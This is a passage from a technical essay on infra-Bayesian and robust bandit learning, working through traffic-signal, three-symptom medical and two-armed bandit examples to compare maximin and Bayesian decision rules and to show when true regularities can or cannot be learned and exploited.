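At the beach intersection, the leisure drivers have a red light for r_B and a green light for g_B in each cycle. The cross drivers have red while the leisure drivers have green. With r_C and g_C defined in the same way for the cinema, the reward is minus the total waiting time:

reward = −½ · [ (r_B² · y_B + g_B² · y_D) / (r_B + g_B) + (r_C² · y_C + g_C² · y_D) / (r_C + g_C) ]

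A driver who arrives at a random moment meets a red light with probability r/(r + g) and then waits r/2 on average. A longer red phase increases both quantities, and multiplying them produces the squares. The formula assumes no queues or traffic jams.

Suppose every cycle lasts 2 units of time, each phase lasts between 0.5 and 1.5, and there are on average 0.8 leisure trips and 0.4 cross trips. For a red phase of length r, the average wait per driver at an intersection is then r²/4, which is 0.0625 when r is 0.5, 0.25 when r is 1 and 0.5625 when r is 1.5.

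With equal phases, everybody waits 0.25 at each intersection. The leisure drivers pass one intersection each and wait 0.8 · 0.25 = 0.2 in total. The cross drivers pass both and wait 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.2. The total wait is 0.4, no matter how the residents divide their trips.

No other setting has a lower worst-case cost. If the red phase is longer on one leisure road than on the other, the worst case is that all the residents take that road. The shorter red phase on the empty road then helps nobody and makes the cross drivers wait longer, so the controller should use the same red phase r on both leisure roads. The cost is then ¼ · [0.8 · r² + 0.8 · (2 − r)²], which is lowest at r = 1. Tossing a coin between two settings doesn't help either, because waiting times grow with the square of the red phase, so the cost of the average setting is never higher than the average cost of the coin toss.

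### The value of a forecast

A controller told that every leisure driver will go to the beach can reduce the total cost from 0.4 to about 0.29. At the beach intersection, it shortens the leisure drivers' red phase to 2/3, which reduces the cost there from 0.3 to 0.267. The cinema intersection has only cross drivers, so the controller gives them the shortest possible red phase, 0.5, which reduces the cost there from 0.1 to 0.025. About 70% of the total reduction comes from the cinema intersection, where no leisure drivers go.

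The same settings are expensive if the forecast is wrong. The table gives the expected cost of three settings for different divisions of the leisure trips.

| Setting | All to the beach | Even split | All to the cinema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal phases | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Best if 75% go to the beach | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Best if all go to the beach | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

The settings in the last row do better than equal phases only if more than 70% of the leisure trips go to the beach. A Bayesian controller that expected an even split, perhaps because it had no reason to favour either destination, would choose equal phases, as the maximin controller does. But it would be relying on the assumed symmetry between the destinations rather than on a worst-case guarantee.

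Some true statements about the residents do not help the controller. If it learns that between 30% and 90% of the leisure trips go to the beach, it still cannot guarantee a cost below 0.4, because the split could be even, and in that case no setting does better. If it learns that the share is at least 75%, it can use the settings in the middle row and guarantee a cost of about 0.37. As in matching pennies, a range helps only if it lies entirely above or entirely below 50%.

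The constants are worth learning even if the split stays open. If there were only 0.2 cross trips, the controller should give the leisure drivers on both roads a red phase of 2/3, for a loss of 0.27 instead of the 0.30 from equal phases. It can learn θ_L by averaging the daily totals of leisure trips, which stay informative even if the residents change their destination every day.

### A patient with three symptoms

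Kosoy's second example is a patient whose condition has three main symptoms, A, B and C. Every month, a doctor chooses a dose of each of several medicines, and each symptom is then either present or absent. The reward depends on the severity of the symptoms and on the cost and long-term risks of the medicines.

Studies have established that after treatment x the chance of symptom A is

f_A(x) + θ_A · g_A(x)

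The functions f_A and g_A are the same for everybody, but each patient has their own constant θ_A between 0 and 1. Suppose there is one medicine and the chance of A at dose x is 0.6 − 0.4 · θ_A · x. If the patient has A in 30% of months at the full dose (x = 1), then θ_A is 0.75. The doctor can infer without trying half the dose that it would give A a chance of 0.45.

The chance of C follows a formula of the same form, with separate functions and a separate constant for each of the four combinations of A and B. Symptom B has no formula, because it may depend on the patient's history in ways nobody understands well.

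To see what leaving B open does, ignore symptom A for now, and suppose that the doctor has two drugs and only wants to prevent C. Under drug 1, C has a chance of 0.5 in months with B and 0.1 in months without it. Under drug 2, the chance is 0.3 either way. If B occurs with probability q, drug 1 gives C a chance of

0.1 + 0.4 · q

Under drug 1, the chance of C can be anything from 0.1 to 0.5. The maximin rule therefore selects drug 2, which keeps it at 0.3. Drug 2 does this by making C independent of B, and it need not make B any rarer. Equal red phases likewise make the waiting time independent of where the residents go. Independence alone is not enough to justify choosing drug 2, though. If drug 2 gave C a chance of 0.55 whether or not B occurs, the doctor should prefer drug 1, whose worst case is 0.5.

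Drug 1 would be the better choice for a patient who rarely has B. If B occurs in one month out of ten, the chance of C under drug 1 is only 0.14. But even a long record in which B was rare does not change the maximin doctor's choice, since the hypothesis allows B to become common at any time, or because of the drug. To choose drug 1, the doctor needs an additional premise, for example that the chance of B under drug 1 is at most 0.25. The chance of C is then at most 0.2. Any upper limit on the chance of B below 0.5 is enough to change the decision.

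The hypothesis also leaves open how B relates to A. Suppose A has a chance of 0.25 under some treatment, and the chance of C is as follows.

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| With A | 0.6 | 0.2 |

In the worst case, B occurs exactly in the months without A. The chance of C is then 0.75 · 0.5 + 0.25 · 0.6 = 0.525. If B were independent of A, the chance of C would be at most 0.425. A doctor who tacitly assumes independence would therefore overestimate how much protection the treatment guarantees.

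A patient who never has B provides no data about how often C accompanies B, but this need not hurt the doctor. Kosoy and Pathak note that in robust bandits of a similar form, a learner does not need to learn about possibilities that nature never uses.

### Why the usual bandit models do not fit

Bandit theory mostly deals with two models. In one, the stochastic bandit, each action has a fixed distribution of rewards, and each round's reward is an independent draw from it. This rules out residents who change their destination with the weather, and a symptom that depends on the patient's history. It also rules out another application that Appel and Kosoy mention, an AI system that manages investments while other traders study its past behaviour and try to profit at its expense.

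In an adversarial bandit, the rewards may change arbitrarily between rounds, but the guarantees require either a limited number of actions or a reward that depends on the action in some regular way, such as linearly. Neither example meets either condition, because phase lengths and doses vary continuously and small changes in them can have large effects.

Suppose the controller gives beach drivers a red phase of 2/3, and the residents all go to the cinema as soon as the red phase on the cinema road drops below 1.2. At 1.2 everyone goes to the beach and the total cost is 0.33. At 1.19 everyone goes to the cinema and the total cost is 0.53. Trying one of these settings teaches a learner little about the cost of the other. The partial hypothesis is true at both settings, since the expected total of leisure trips is still 0.8.

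With three medicines, allowing only ten doses of each limits the actions to 1,000 treatments. Exp3, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits, has a regret bound of about √(K · T) after T rounds with K actions, ignoring constants and logarithms. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound on its average regret would take about 100,000 months, more than 8,000 years, to fall to 0.1. The bound also compares Exp3 only with the best of these 1,000 treatments, and a dose between two of the allowed ones might work much better.

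With only two drugs, the doctor doesn't need the new theory. Kosoy and Pathak confirm that ordinary adversarial algorithms are sufficient for robust bandits with finitely many actions. These algorithms may even give a stronger guarantee. If B occurs in one month out of ten whatever the doctor prescribes, Exp3 approaches the results of drug 1, with C in 14% of months, while the maximin benchmark only requires keeping C to 30%.

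Kosoy proves that in both of her examples some learner has regret of order √T over T rounds, up to logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the number of days or months therefore roughly halves the bound on the average shortfall. The bound also contains factors that depend on the problem, so the city or the doctor can't work out how long to wait from the rate alone. Appel and Kosoy later improved one of these factors, with a bound that grows in proportion to the dimension of the hypothesis class instead of its square.

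The benchmark is again the maximin value, so the learner in the traffic example is guaranteed a loss close to 0.4. If the residents always go to the beach, it can keep incurring a loss of 0.4 forever without regret, although 0.29 was possible. Kosoy explicitly assumes that the setting with the best worst case is good enough. She also points out that the usual alternative benchmark, the best action in hindsight, is undefined here. Nature chooses an outcome only for the setting the controller uses, so there is no fact about what the drivers would have done under another one.

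Both examples also treat each round as a separate decision. The chance of A can depend only on this month's doses, so the doctor's hypothesis cannot express that a medicine builds up in the body. Kosoy's post *linear infra bayesian bandits* describes the result as a toy-model test of whether infra-Bayesian learners would need impractical amounts of data. The post leaves open whether methods for such simple linear models will have a place in a final theory of learning.

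### Two arms with known ranges

Kosoy's results are theorems, whereas Aryal and colleagues ran simulations with the program they tested on Newcomb's problem. One simulation used the two arms whose chances lie between 0.3 and 0.7 and between 0.4 and 0.8. The program always pulls the second arm.

They compared it with Bayesian agents that were each certain of one corner of the allowed region, and measured regret relative to the truly better arm. The table shows an agent's average loss per pull for each arm.

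| True chances (first arm, second arm) | Loss from the first arm | Loss from the second arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.3, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.7, 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |

A Bayesian that is certain of the third row pulls the first arm and can lose up to 0.5 per pull. The infra-Bayesian agent can lose at most 0.3, so Aryal and colleagues conclude that its worst-case regret is lower.

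This comparison depends heavily on the choice of prior. A Bayesian that is certain of any of the other three corners also pulls the second arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior over the allowed region selects the second arm as well, since it gives the two arms expected chances of 0.5 and 0.6. They argue that a Bayesian needs a prior before it can act, and that the ranges do not supply one. The experiment supports this, but it does not show that a sensible Bayesian would do worse.

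The maximin rule also does not minimize the regret that the experiment measures. An agent could instead pull the first arm with probability 3/8 and the second with probability 5/8. If the chances cannot depend on its random choice, its regret is at most about 0.19 per pull, well below 0.3, but its guaranteed average reward falls from 0.4 to about 0.36. The agent should randomize if it cares more about avoiding large missed gains than about a high minimum, and otherwise stay with the second arm.

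### An arm that may hide a large loss

In the second experiment, the agents have to learn which of two arms pays more often. One pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the arm that pays more often also sometimes produces a loss of 1,000. A safe world has no such losses.

All the agents start with the same probabilities for which arm pays more often. The Bayesian agents also assign a probability to the world being risky. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't, and evaluates each arm by the worse of the two kinds of world. In the results below, the Bayesian agents always pull the arm with the highest expected reward. The catastrophe rate is the share of runs in which the agent suffered the large loss.

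| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian with the right prior, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. Choosing by Thompson sampling instead of by expected reward hardly helps the Bayesian with the wrong prior, which has a catastrophe rate of 64.5% and a median regret of 595.2 under Thompson sampling, compared with 7.5% and 28.8 with the right prior.

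The figures fit runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of the large loss on each pull of the trap. The trap is then worth an average of 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull, 9.6 less than the other arm, so a median regret of 9.6 corresponds to a single pull of the trap. The Bayesian with the wrong prior keeps pulling the trap until the first large loss reveals that the world is risky. The chance of at least one such loss in 100 pulls is about 63%.

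The same arithmetic explains the agents' choices. Let w be the probability that a given arm is the one that pays more often. One pull of that arm is worth 0.3 + 0.4 · w in a safe world and 0.3 − 9.6 · w in a risky one. The risky value is always the lower, so the infra-Bayesian agent chooses the arm with the smaller w. In other words, it learns which arm pays more often and then pulls the other one. For a Bayesian that gives a risky world probability α, a pull is worth

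0.3 + (0.4 − 10 · α) · w

The Bayesian therefore chooses the better-paying arm if α is below 4% and avoids it if α is above 4%. A prior of 1% fails in mostly risky worlds because it is below this threshold. A Bayesian with a prior of 50% would also have avoided the trap, even though 50% is far from the true 99%.

In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution increases its regret. Its median regret is 39.6, which corresponds to pulling the worse arm 99 times out of 100, while the median for the Bayesian with the right prior is 0.4. The median doesn't reflect the rare runs in which the Bayesian meets a trap. Its expected regret in each of those is about 600, but if one world in a hundred is risky, they add only about 6 to its average, so the Bayesian still does clearly better.

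A designer who thinks avoiding a catastrophe matters more than average reward can still use a Bayesian agent and set a larger loss for the catastrophe. With a loss of 10,000, the threshold falls from 4% to 0.4%, so a Bayesian agent with a 1% prior on risky worlds avoids the higher-reward arm.

A more informative partial hypothesis would also avoid most of the loss in safe worlds. Suppose the designer knows only that the chance of a risky world is between 0 and 3%. In the worst case, a pull is worth 0.3 + 0.1 · w, so the maximin agent now chooses the higher-reward arm. The agent in the experiment is so cautious because its hypothesis allows every probability from 0 to 1. The choice is harder for a designer who cannot justify an upper limit below 4%. Leaving the probability open then protects the agent if traps are common but loses about 40 per run if they are rare.

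Aryal and colleagues describe the program as a proof of concept. It handles only problems with a few possible outcomes, a small set of hypotheses and no states that carry over from one choice to the next. They also note that its regret grows linearly with the number of rounds. In a safe world, the agent loses 0.4 per pull relative to the better arm, because it avoids the only arm from which it could learn whether the world is safe.

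Their regret measures the shortfall against an agent that knows the true world, so it is not directly comparable with Kosoy's. In a safe world, an agent that earns 0.3 per pull falls further behind the informed agent with every pull. The same agent has almost no regret when measured against the maximin value of "the world may be safe or risky", which cannot exceed 0.3 per pull.

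## Which regularities a learning agent can exploit

So far, the agent has mostly known which partial hypothesis was true. A learning agent has only a list of hypotheses, some true and some false, and must act to find out which ones it can use.

### What low regret guarantees

Suppose a learner's regret over T rounds is at most R(T) for every hypothesis on its list, in every environment consistent with that hypothesis. By the definition of regret, its expected average reward is then at least

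V_H − R(T)/T

for every true hypothesis H, where V_H is the maximin value of H. As in the example of the urn with 60 red balls, the true hypothesis with the highest maximin value gives the strongest bound. Appel and Kosoy point out that such a learner therefore takes advantage of environments that are not hostile.

Suppose a learner can choose among three slot machines that pay between 0 and 1 per pull. Two hypotheses on its list are true: machine 1 always pays at least 0.4 on average, and machine 2 always pays at least 0.6 on average. Each hypothesis allows any payoffs from the other machines, so their maximin values are 0.4 and 0.6. If the learner's regret relative to 0.6 is at most 5√T after T pulls, its average reward is at least 0.1 after 100 pulls, 0.55 after 10,000 and 0.595 after a million. The weaker hypothesis doesn't lower these bounds. But if machine 3 pays 0.9 and no hypothesis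 on the list covers it, the learner may never find out.

The bound also applies to each hypothesis separately, not to their combination. Suppose each round produces two bits. Before seeing either, the agent can pass or guess the first bit. A correct guess gains 1 and a wrong guess loses 1. Two rules are true: the bits always match, and the second bit is always 0. Neither rule alone determines the first bit, so neither guarantees a gain. Together they imply that the first bit is 0, which is worth 1 per round. A learner that has only the two individual rules is guaranteed an average of about 0, so the designer should add their combination as a third hypothesis.

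Adding combinations of rules as hypotheses requires little extra data. Twenty rules have about a million combinations, but Appel and Kosoy's bound on forecasting error grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, and that logarithm rises from 3 to about 14. Computing time is a bigger problem, because their algorithm has to keep track of every combination.

That algorithm has two parts. The first forecasts the outcome of each action with an imaginary betting market like the one in Kosoy's convergence proof. Besides the gamblers for the hypotheses, this market has a pessimist, who bets that the reward forecasts are too high. The pessimist is necessary because a forecast can agree with a true hypothesis and still be too high. For example, if an action earns 0.8 and the hypothesis is that it earns at least 0.7, a forecast of 0.9 never conflicts with the hypothesis, so only the pessimist's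 profits push the forecast down.

The second part chooses actions at random, with probabilities that balance two aims. For each hypothesis, either the forecast reward should be close to the reward the hypothesis secures, or the outcomes should help show whether it conflicts with the forecasts.

### A learner that starts with too few possibilities

Kosoy and Pathak describe a different algorithm for a narrower problem, in which the calculations are also fast. An action is a point x in a ball, an outcome is a point y in another ball, and the reward is a linear function of both. The true rule is a set of linear equations that connect the action to the expected outcome. The learner knows how many equations there are but not their coefficients.

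In a small example, the action is a dial setting x between −1 and 1, and the outcome is two numbers, u and v, whose squares add up to at most 1. The true rule is that the expected value of u is 0.4 + 0.4x. The rule does not specify v. The reward is v − 0.1x, so a higher x lowers the reward slightly for a given v. But a higher x also raises the expected value of u, which limits how low v can average. At x = 1, u averages 0.8 and v cannot average below −0.6, so the expected reward is at least −0.7. At x = −1, u averages 0 and v can average −1, for an expected reward of −0.9. Of all settings, x = 1 has the best worst case.

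The simple version of the algorithm works in blocks of n rounds and keeps the same action throughout a block.

1. The learner keeps a set of combinations of action and average outcome that it currently considers possible. The set is an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, which at first is too small to contain any combination.
2. If some action has no outcome in the ellipsoid, the learner plays that action. Otherwise it finds the worst reward of each action over the outcomes in the ellipsoid, and plays the action whose worst reward is highest.
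3. At the end of the block, it averages the n outcomes. If the action and this average lie outside the ellipsoid, it stretches the ellipsoid to include them. If not, it changes nothing.

In formulas, a combination is the vector w = (1, x, y), and the ellipsoid is

E = { w : wᵀ V⁻¹ w ≤ 1 }

where the matrix V starts as the identity matrix divided by n. A surprising combination w changes V to V + w wᵀ.

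Suppose that in the dial example v is always 0 at first and there are no random errors. The learner might begin with x = −1 and then x = 1, since neither setting has an outcome in the ellipsoid yet. After these two surprises, the ellipsoid contains an outcome for every setting in between, always with v close to 0. The best setting now seems to be x = −1, with a reward of 0.1. The learner plays it and earns 0.1.

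If v later drops to −1, the learner earns −0.9 per round for one block, 0.2 less than the maximin value. The average then lies outside the ellipsoid, so the learner stretches the ellipsoid. The worst reward for x = −1 is now about −0.9, so the learner switches to x = 1. It still underestimates how low v can fall there, but even if v falls to −0.6, the reward is −0.7, which is the maximin value.

If v stays at 0 forever, the learner never discovers that v could have been anything else, but it doesn't need to, because it earns 0.1 in every round, far more than the rule guarantees. The small ellipsoid makes the learner too optimistic about what nature might do. As long as the average outcome stays inside the ellipsoid, the reward is about as good as the learner expected, which is at least about as high as the true maximin value. If the average leaves the ellipsoid, the learner has discovered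 a new possibility. Each discovery increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least 41%, and the combinations have limited length, so the number of discoveries grows only with the logarithm of n.

Kosoy and Pathak also require the outcomes allowed by the equations to extend well inside the ball, not just touch its edge. If the equation is u = 1, v must be 0. If the learner estimates u as 0.99, however, v can be anything between −0.14 and 0.14. Near the edge, a small error in an equation therefore becomes a much larger error in the worst case.

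### How fast the regret grows

Random errors in the block averages are about 1/√n, so a block without a surprise costs at most about √n in total. A surprising block may cost an amount proportional to n. With about T/n blocks, the regret is at most about

n · log n + T/√n

Longer blocks make the averages more accurate, but each surprise adds more regret. The best compromise is a block length of n = T^(2/3), which gives a regret of about T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic and problem-dependent factors. For a million rounds, that means 100 blocks of 10,000 rounds.

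The full version ends a block early if the outcomes are surprising. It also replaces the sharp boundary of the ellipsoid by a penalty. When the learner evaluates an action, it considers every outcome in the ball, but outcomes far from the ellipsoid count as less threatening:

U(x) = min over y of [ r(x, y) + λ · p(x, y) ]

Here p(x, y) is wᵀV⁻¹w, the quantity that defined the ellipsoid, and λ is about √T. The learner plays the action with the highest U and recomputes the average outcome after every round. It ends the block once the number of rounds multiplied by p for the average outcome reaches 1. This takes four rounds if p is 0.25 and 10,000 if p is 0.0001.

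The shortfall over a block of n rounds is now at most about λ + n/λ. There are about log T blocks, so the total is at most about λ · log T + T/λ, which is √T up to logarithms when λ is about √T. Kosoy and Pathak mostly proved the T^(2/3) bound themselves, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra used their notes to improve it to √T. If we ignore all other factors, the average shortfall per round drops to 0.01 after a million rounds under the T^(2/3) bound and after 10,000 under the √T bound.

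In general, no learner can achieve regret below order √T. Kosoy and Pathak's problem includes the ordinary linear bandit, in which the expected reward is an unknown linear function of the action, and earlier work had shown that this bandit requires regret of order √T. Because rewards are noisy, it takes about 1/ε² rounds to detect a difference of ε in average reward, so a learner can't reliably detect a difference of 1/√T within T rounds. Losing that much in every round adds up to a regret of √T.

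An agent can learn faster when there is a gap between the hypotheses. Kosoy proves that regret then grows only with the logarithm of T. A gap means that whenever a hypothesis is at least as optimistic as the true one and recommends a worse action, the two predict clearly different outcomes for that action, so the agent discovers the mistake quickly.

These results hold only for particular kinds of rules and feedback. A true regularity can be useless to a learner for several reasons.

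### Rules that no payoff depends on

A true rule helps the agent only if it raises the maximin value. Suppose the agent sees the paired bits of the running example but can bet only on the free ones, at even odds. Its maximin value is still 0, even though it can learn to forecast every copied bit perfectly. Similarly, the doubling map doesn't help an observer who sees one digit at a time, and a rule about a limiting frequency doesn't help when every bet has a deadline.

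More data and faster computers don't help here, because the agent may already know the rule with certainty. A different set of available bets might help, or a second rule, as with the matching bits whose second bit was always 0. A designer who wants a learner to earn more should therefore first ask which decision the rule would change. In matching pennies, learning that the opponent shows heads at most 80% of the time didn't change any decision.

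### Rules that the feedback hides

A rule may be worth a lot to an agent that knows it and still be very hard to learn. Kosoy's thesis contains an example in which the learner sees the complete outcome of every round. An action is a direction in D-dimensional space, represented by a vector x of length 1. An outcome is a vector y of length at most 1, and the reward is the dot product x · y. In a limiting case of the example, the rule is an inequality,

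u · y ≤ ½

for the expected outcome y and some unknown direction u. An agent that knows u chooses the opposite direction, −u. Its reward is then −u · y, which is at least −½ on average.

Nature can keep a learner from finding this direction by always giving an outcome that points exactly opposite to the learner's action and has length 0.6. The reward is then −0.6, which is 0.1 below the maximin value. The rule allows this outcome unless the action is within about 34 degrees of the best direction. The learner already knew the direction of its action, so it learns only that the best direction is not within about 34 degrees of that action. It therefore has to search the whole sphere of directions, which takes at least 12 tries in three dimensions, about 2,600 in 11 and more than a million in 21.

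For a longer game, nature can choose a smaller shortfall that is harder to escape. Kosoy proves that the regret is then at least of order

T^((D−3)/(D−1))

for D of at least 4. The exponent is 0.5 in five dimensions, 0.8 in 11 and 0.9 in 21. Some learners may still have an average regret that tends to 0, but the time they need grows out of all proportion as dimensions are added.

If the rule were instead the equation u · y = ½, every outcome would give the learner a linear equation for u. Without noise, D independent outcomes would determine u. If all the outcomes came from a smaller space, the learner would need only the part of u that applies to that space. This is why Kosoy's general √T theorem covers rules that are equations but not rules that are inequalities.

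Some inequalities are learnable. Appel and Kosoy's bound for robust Markov decision processes relies on hypotheses that specify one recommended action in each state and a lower limit for the expected value of the reward plus a number that depends on the next state. The hypotheses place no constraints on other actions. They are learnable because there are finitely many states and actions and the learner sees which state it reaches. A designer may therefore be able to make an inequality learnable by reducing a sphere of directions to a few sensible actions, though these may leave out the best direction. Kosoy's learner already sees the whole outcome, so extra observations would help it only if they carried information about u.

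The problem is more common when the agent observes only its reward. Suppose the expected reward of an action x is at least u · x, for an unknown direction u. An agent that knows u can choose x = u and guarantee itself an expected reward of at least 1. But the reward can be exactly 0.9 for every action more than 26 degrees away from u, so an agent that doesn't know u sees only 0.9 until it tries an action within that angle. If the expected reward were exactly u · x, the agent could find u by trying D actions at right angles to one another, where D is the number of dimensions.

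Kosoy reports running into this obstacle in her early attempts to prove regret bounds. Replacing the inequality with an equation about the expected reward doesn't remove the obstacle, because such an equation either fixes the expected reward completely or leaves it undetermined.

Her partial remedy is to record powers of the reward as well. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that the expected square of the reward is 0.36. The expected reward can then be anything from 0.36 (if every reward is 0 or 1) to 0.6 (if every reward is the same), so this equation still leaves it partly open. The learner can check the equation without a new sensor by averaging the squares of its rewards. But the remedy requires a true rule of this form, which the original inequality may not supply.

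### Tests that the agent cannot undo

Some regularities affect rewards only after it is too late for the agent to exploit them. For example, suppose a machine has three buttons, a, b and c. Pressing a or b pays nothing. The first press of c starts a payout that lasts as many steps as the agent has already taken, and after that the machine never pays again. In world A, the chance of earning 1 at each step of the payout is the share of a among the earlier presses. In world B, it is the share of b.

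If the agent presses *a* 1,000 times and then *c*, it earns 1,000 in world A and nothing in world B. The two worlds look identical until the agent presses *c*, and by then it can no longer change what fraction of the possible payout it gets in each. The two fractions always add up to one, so in at least one of the worlds the agent misses at least half of the possible payout, however long it waits and however much it computes.

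Watching somebody who knows the answer might not help either. One wrong press among 1,000 loses only one unit, so an adviser who avoids only serious mistakes could choose randomly between a and b each time. The agent would learn when to press c, but not which of the other buttons to press first.

Even if a partial hypothesis doesn't specify which world the agent is in, the agent can earn about 500 in either world, the maximin value, by pressing a and b equally often. To earn more, it needs to find out which world it is in while it can still use the answer. A second machine of the same kind would be enough, as would a trial payout after ten presses, if it didn't end the game.

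The regret bounds of Appel and Kosoy assume that such tests are available. In their setting, a hypothesis assigns the same credal set to an action in every round, so a bad choice never removes later options. In a robust Markov decision process, an action can have lasting effects within an episode, but these effects don't carry over to the next episode. If the agent's whole life is one episode, T is 1 and the bounds are uninformative. The trap arms in Aryal and colleagues' experiment were a milder case because an agent could keep choosing after a large loss.

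### Rules that take too long to compute

An agent also has to turn a rule into an action. Kosoy and Pathak's learner picks the action whose worst possible outcome is best. Because the sets of actions and outcomes are both balls, the learner can rewrite this max-min problem as a single maximization with a fixed number of quadratic constraints, for which a fast method exists. Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, and computer scientists believe that no fast method solves every case of an NP-hard problem.

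One such change gives the set of actions corners. Take a network of points and links, and let the agent set a dial between −1 and 1 for each point. The outcome has one coordinate for every link and one more, which is the reward. The agent knows the rule, which fixes the expected coordinate of each link at a small multiple of the difference between the two dials that the link connects. The squares of all coordinates add up to at most 1, so the worst expected reward is

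−√(1 − sum of the squared link coordinates)

The agent does best if it turns every dial to −1 or 1 so that as many links as possible connect dials with opposite settings. This is the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard. With 100 dials, there are about 6 · 10^29 ways to divide them into two groups. Even though the agent knows the rule completely, it can't be sure of finding the best action in a reasonable time.

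Kosoy and Pathak prove similar results for two other changes. In one, the action also affects the coefficients of the outcome in the equations. In the other, the outcomes form a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list. This second case is ordinary and arises, for example, when the outcome is the combination of symptoms a patient has. NP-hardness concerns how the work grows with the size of the problem, so three symptoms, with their eight combinations, need not cause difficulty.

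For a simplex, the designer can weaken the hypothesis by enclosing the simplex in a ball and keeping the same equations. Everything that was possible before remains possible, so the hypothesis is still true, and the fast learner applies if the reward is linear. However, the maximin value is lower, because the ball also contains points that are not probability distributions. With three outcomes, no equations and a reward of 1 for the third outcome, the worst-case value is 0 over the simplex but −1/3 over the smallest ball that encloses it.

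Learning can be hard even when it is easy to act on a known rule. Suppose 100 people include a hidden team of ten. In every round, each pair of people gets a score from 0 to 1, and the rule is that all pairs within the team score 1. The agent names ten people and earns the average score of their pairs. If it knows the team, it can name them and earn 1. But if the scores are all 0 or 1 and stay the same in every round, an agent that doesn't know the team must find ten people whose pairs all score 1 to have low regret. There are about 17 trillion groups of ten, and the general version of this task, the clique problem, is again NP-hard.

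The first round shows the learner all the data it will ever get. With unlimited computing power, it would have no regret from the second round on. A hint about who is on the team would help the learner here, but more observations of the same kind would not.

Kosoy and Pathak count a learner as efficient only if its regret stays below T raised to a fixed exponent less than 1. Otherwise, a slow learner could qualify by delaying its long calculation until T was large enough to make the running time look modest.

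Pseudorandom bits are a more familiar case of a rule that takes too much computation to use. A pseudorandom generator is a program that expands a short random seed into a long sequence of bits. If the generator is secure, no feasible calculation can distinguish these bits from fair coin flips. The hypothesis that a sequence comes from a particular generator with an unknown 256-bit seed is a known law with an unknown starting state. In the game where a correct guess gains 1 and a wrong one loses 1, an agent with unlimited computing power could decline to guess roughly the first 256 bits, work out the seed, and guess almost all the rest correctly, gaining about 740 over 1,000 bits. A real agent would have to search about 10^77 seeds, so in practice it cannot use the rule to guarantee a gain.

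Nobody has proved that any generator is secure, and a better method of attack could suddenly make such a rule valuable. Until then, if the seed is random, the agent can treat the bits as fair coin flips and accept bets at odds of 1.1 to 1, for an average gain of 0.05 per bit. This simpler hypothesis is false, but the agent could not detect the difference with any feasible betting strategy.

### Rules that fail once the agent relies on them

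The last difficulty arises when other agents respond, like the traders who try to exploit the investment system in Appel and Kosoy's example.

Suppose that a share has risen on 60% of past Mondays. To profit from this pattern, the system would have to buy on Mondays, but the records cover only Mondays on which it did not buy. A hypothesis about buying has to hold after every history, including one in which the system has bought on 50 Mondays in a row. If other traders notice the habit and buy just before the system does, the rule "the price rises with probability at least 0.6 when the system buys" becomes false, and the regret guarantee for that hypothesis no longer applies.

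A hypothesis that includes the response may still hold. Let the rule be that each share gains at least 20 cents on average, minus 2 cents for every hundred shares in the order, whatever happened before. An order of q hundred shares then gains at least

20q − 2q²

dollars on average. The best order is 500 shares, which secures $50. A system that ignored the response and bought 2,000 shares could lose $400 on average. The system could learn the two constants by trying orders of different sizes, provided they stay the same as the other traders gain experience.

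Data on other traders' orders would show earlier whether they do. If the traders profit by predicting when the system will buy, random timing may also help, as random choice did in matching pennies. More computing power is less reliable, because the other traders can acquire it too.

A learner also benefits from including in its list a hypothesis that no trader can make false, such as "not trading earns 0". If the learner has low regret against that hypothesis, its expected total loss is at most its regret bound, even if every market pattern it finds disappears as soon as it starts to trade.
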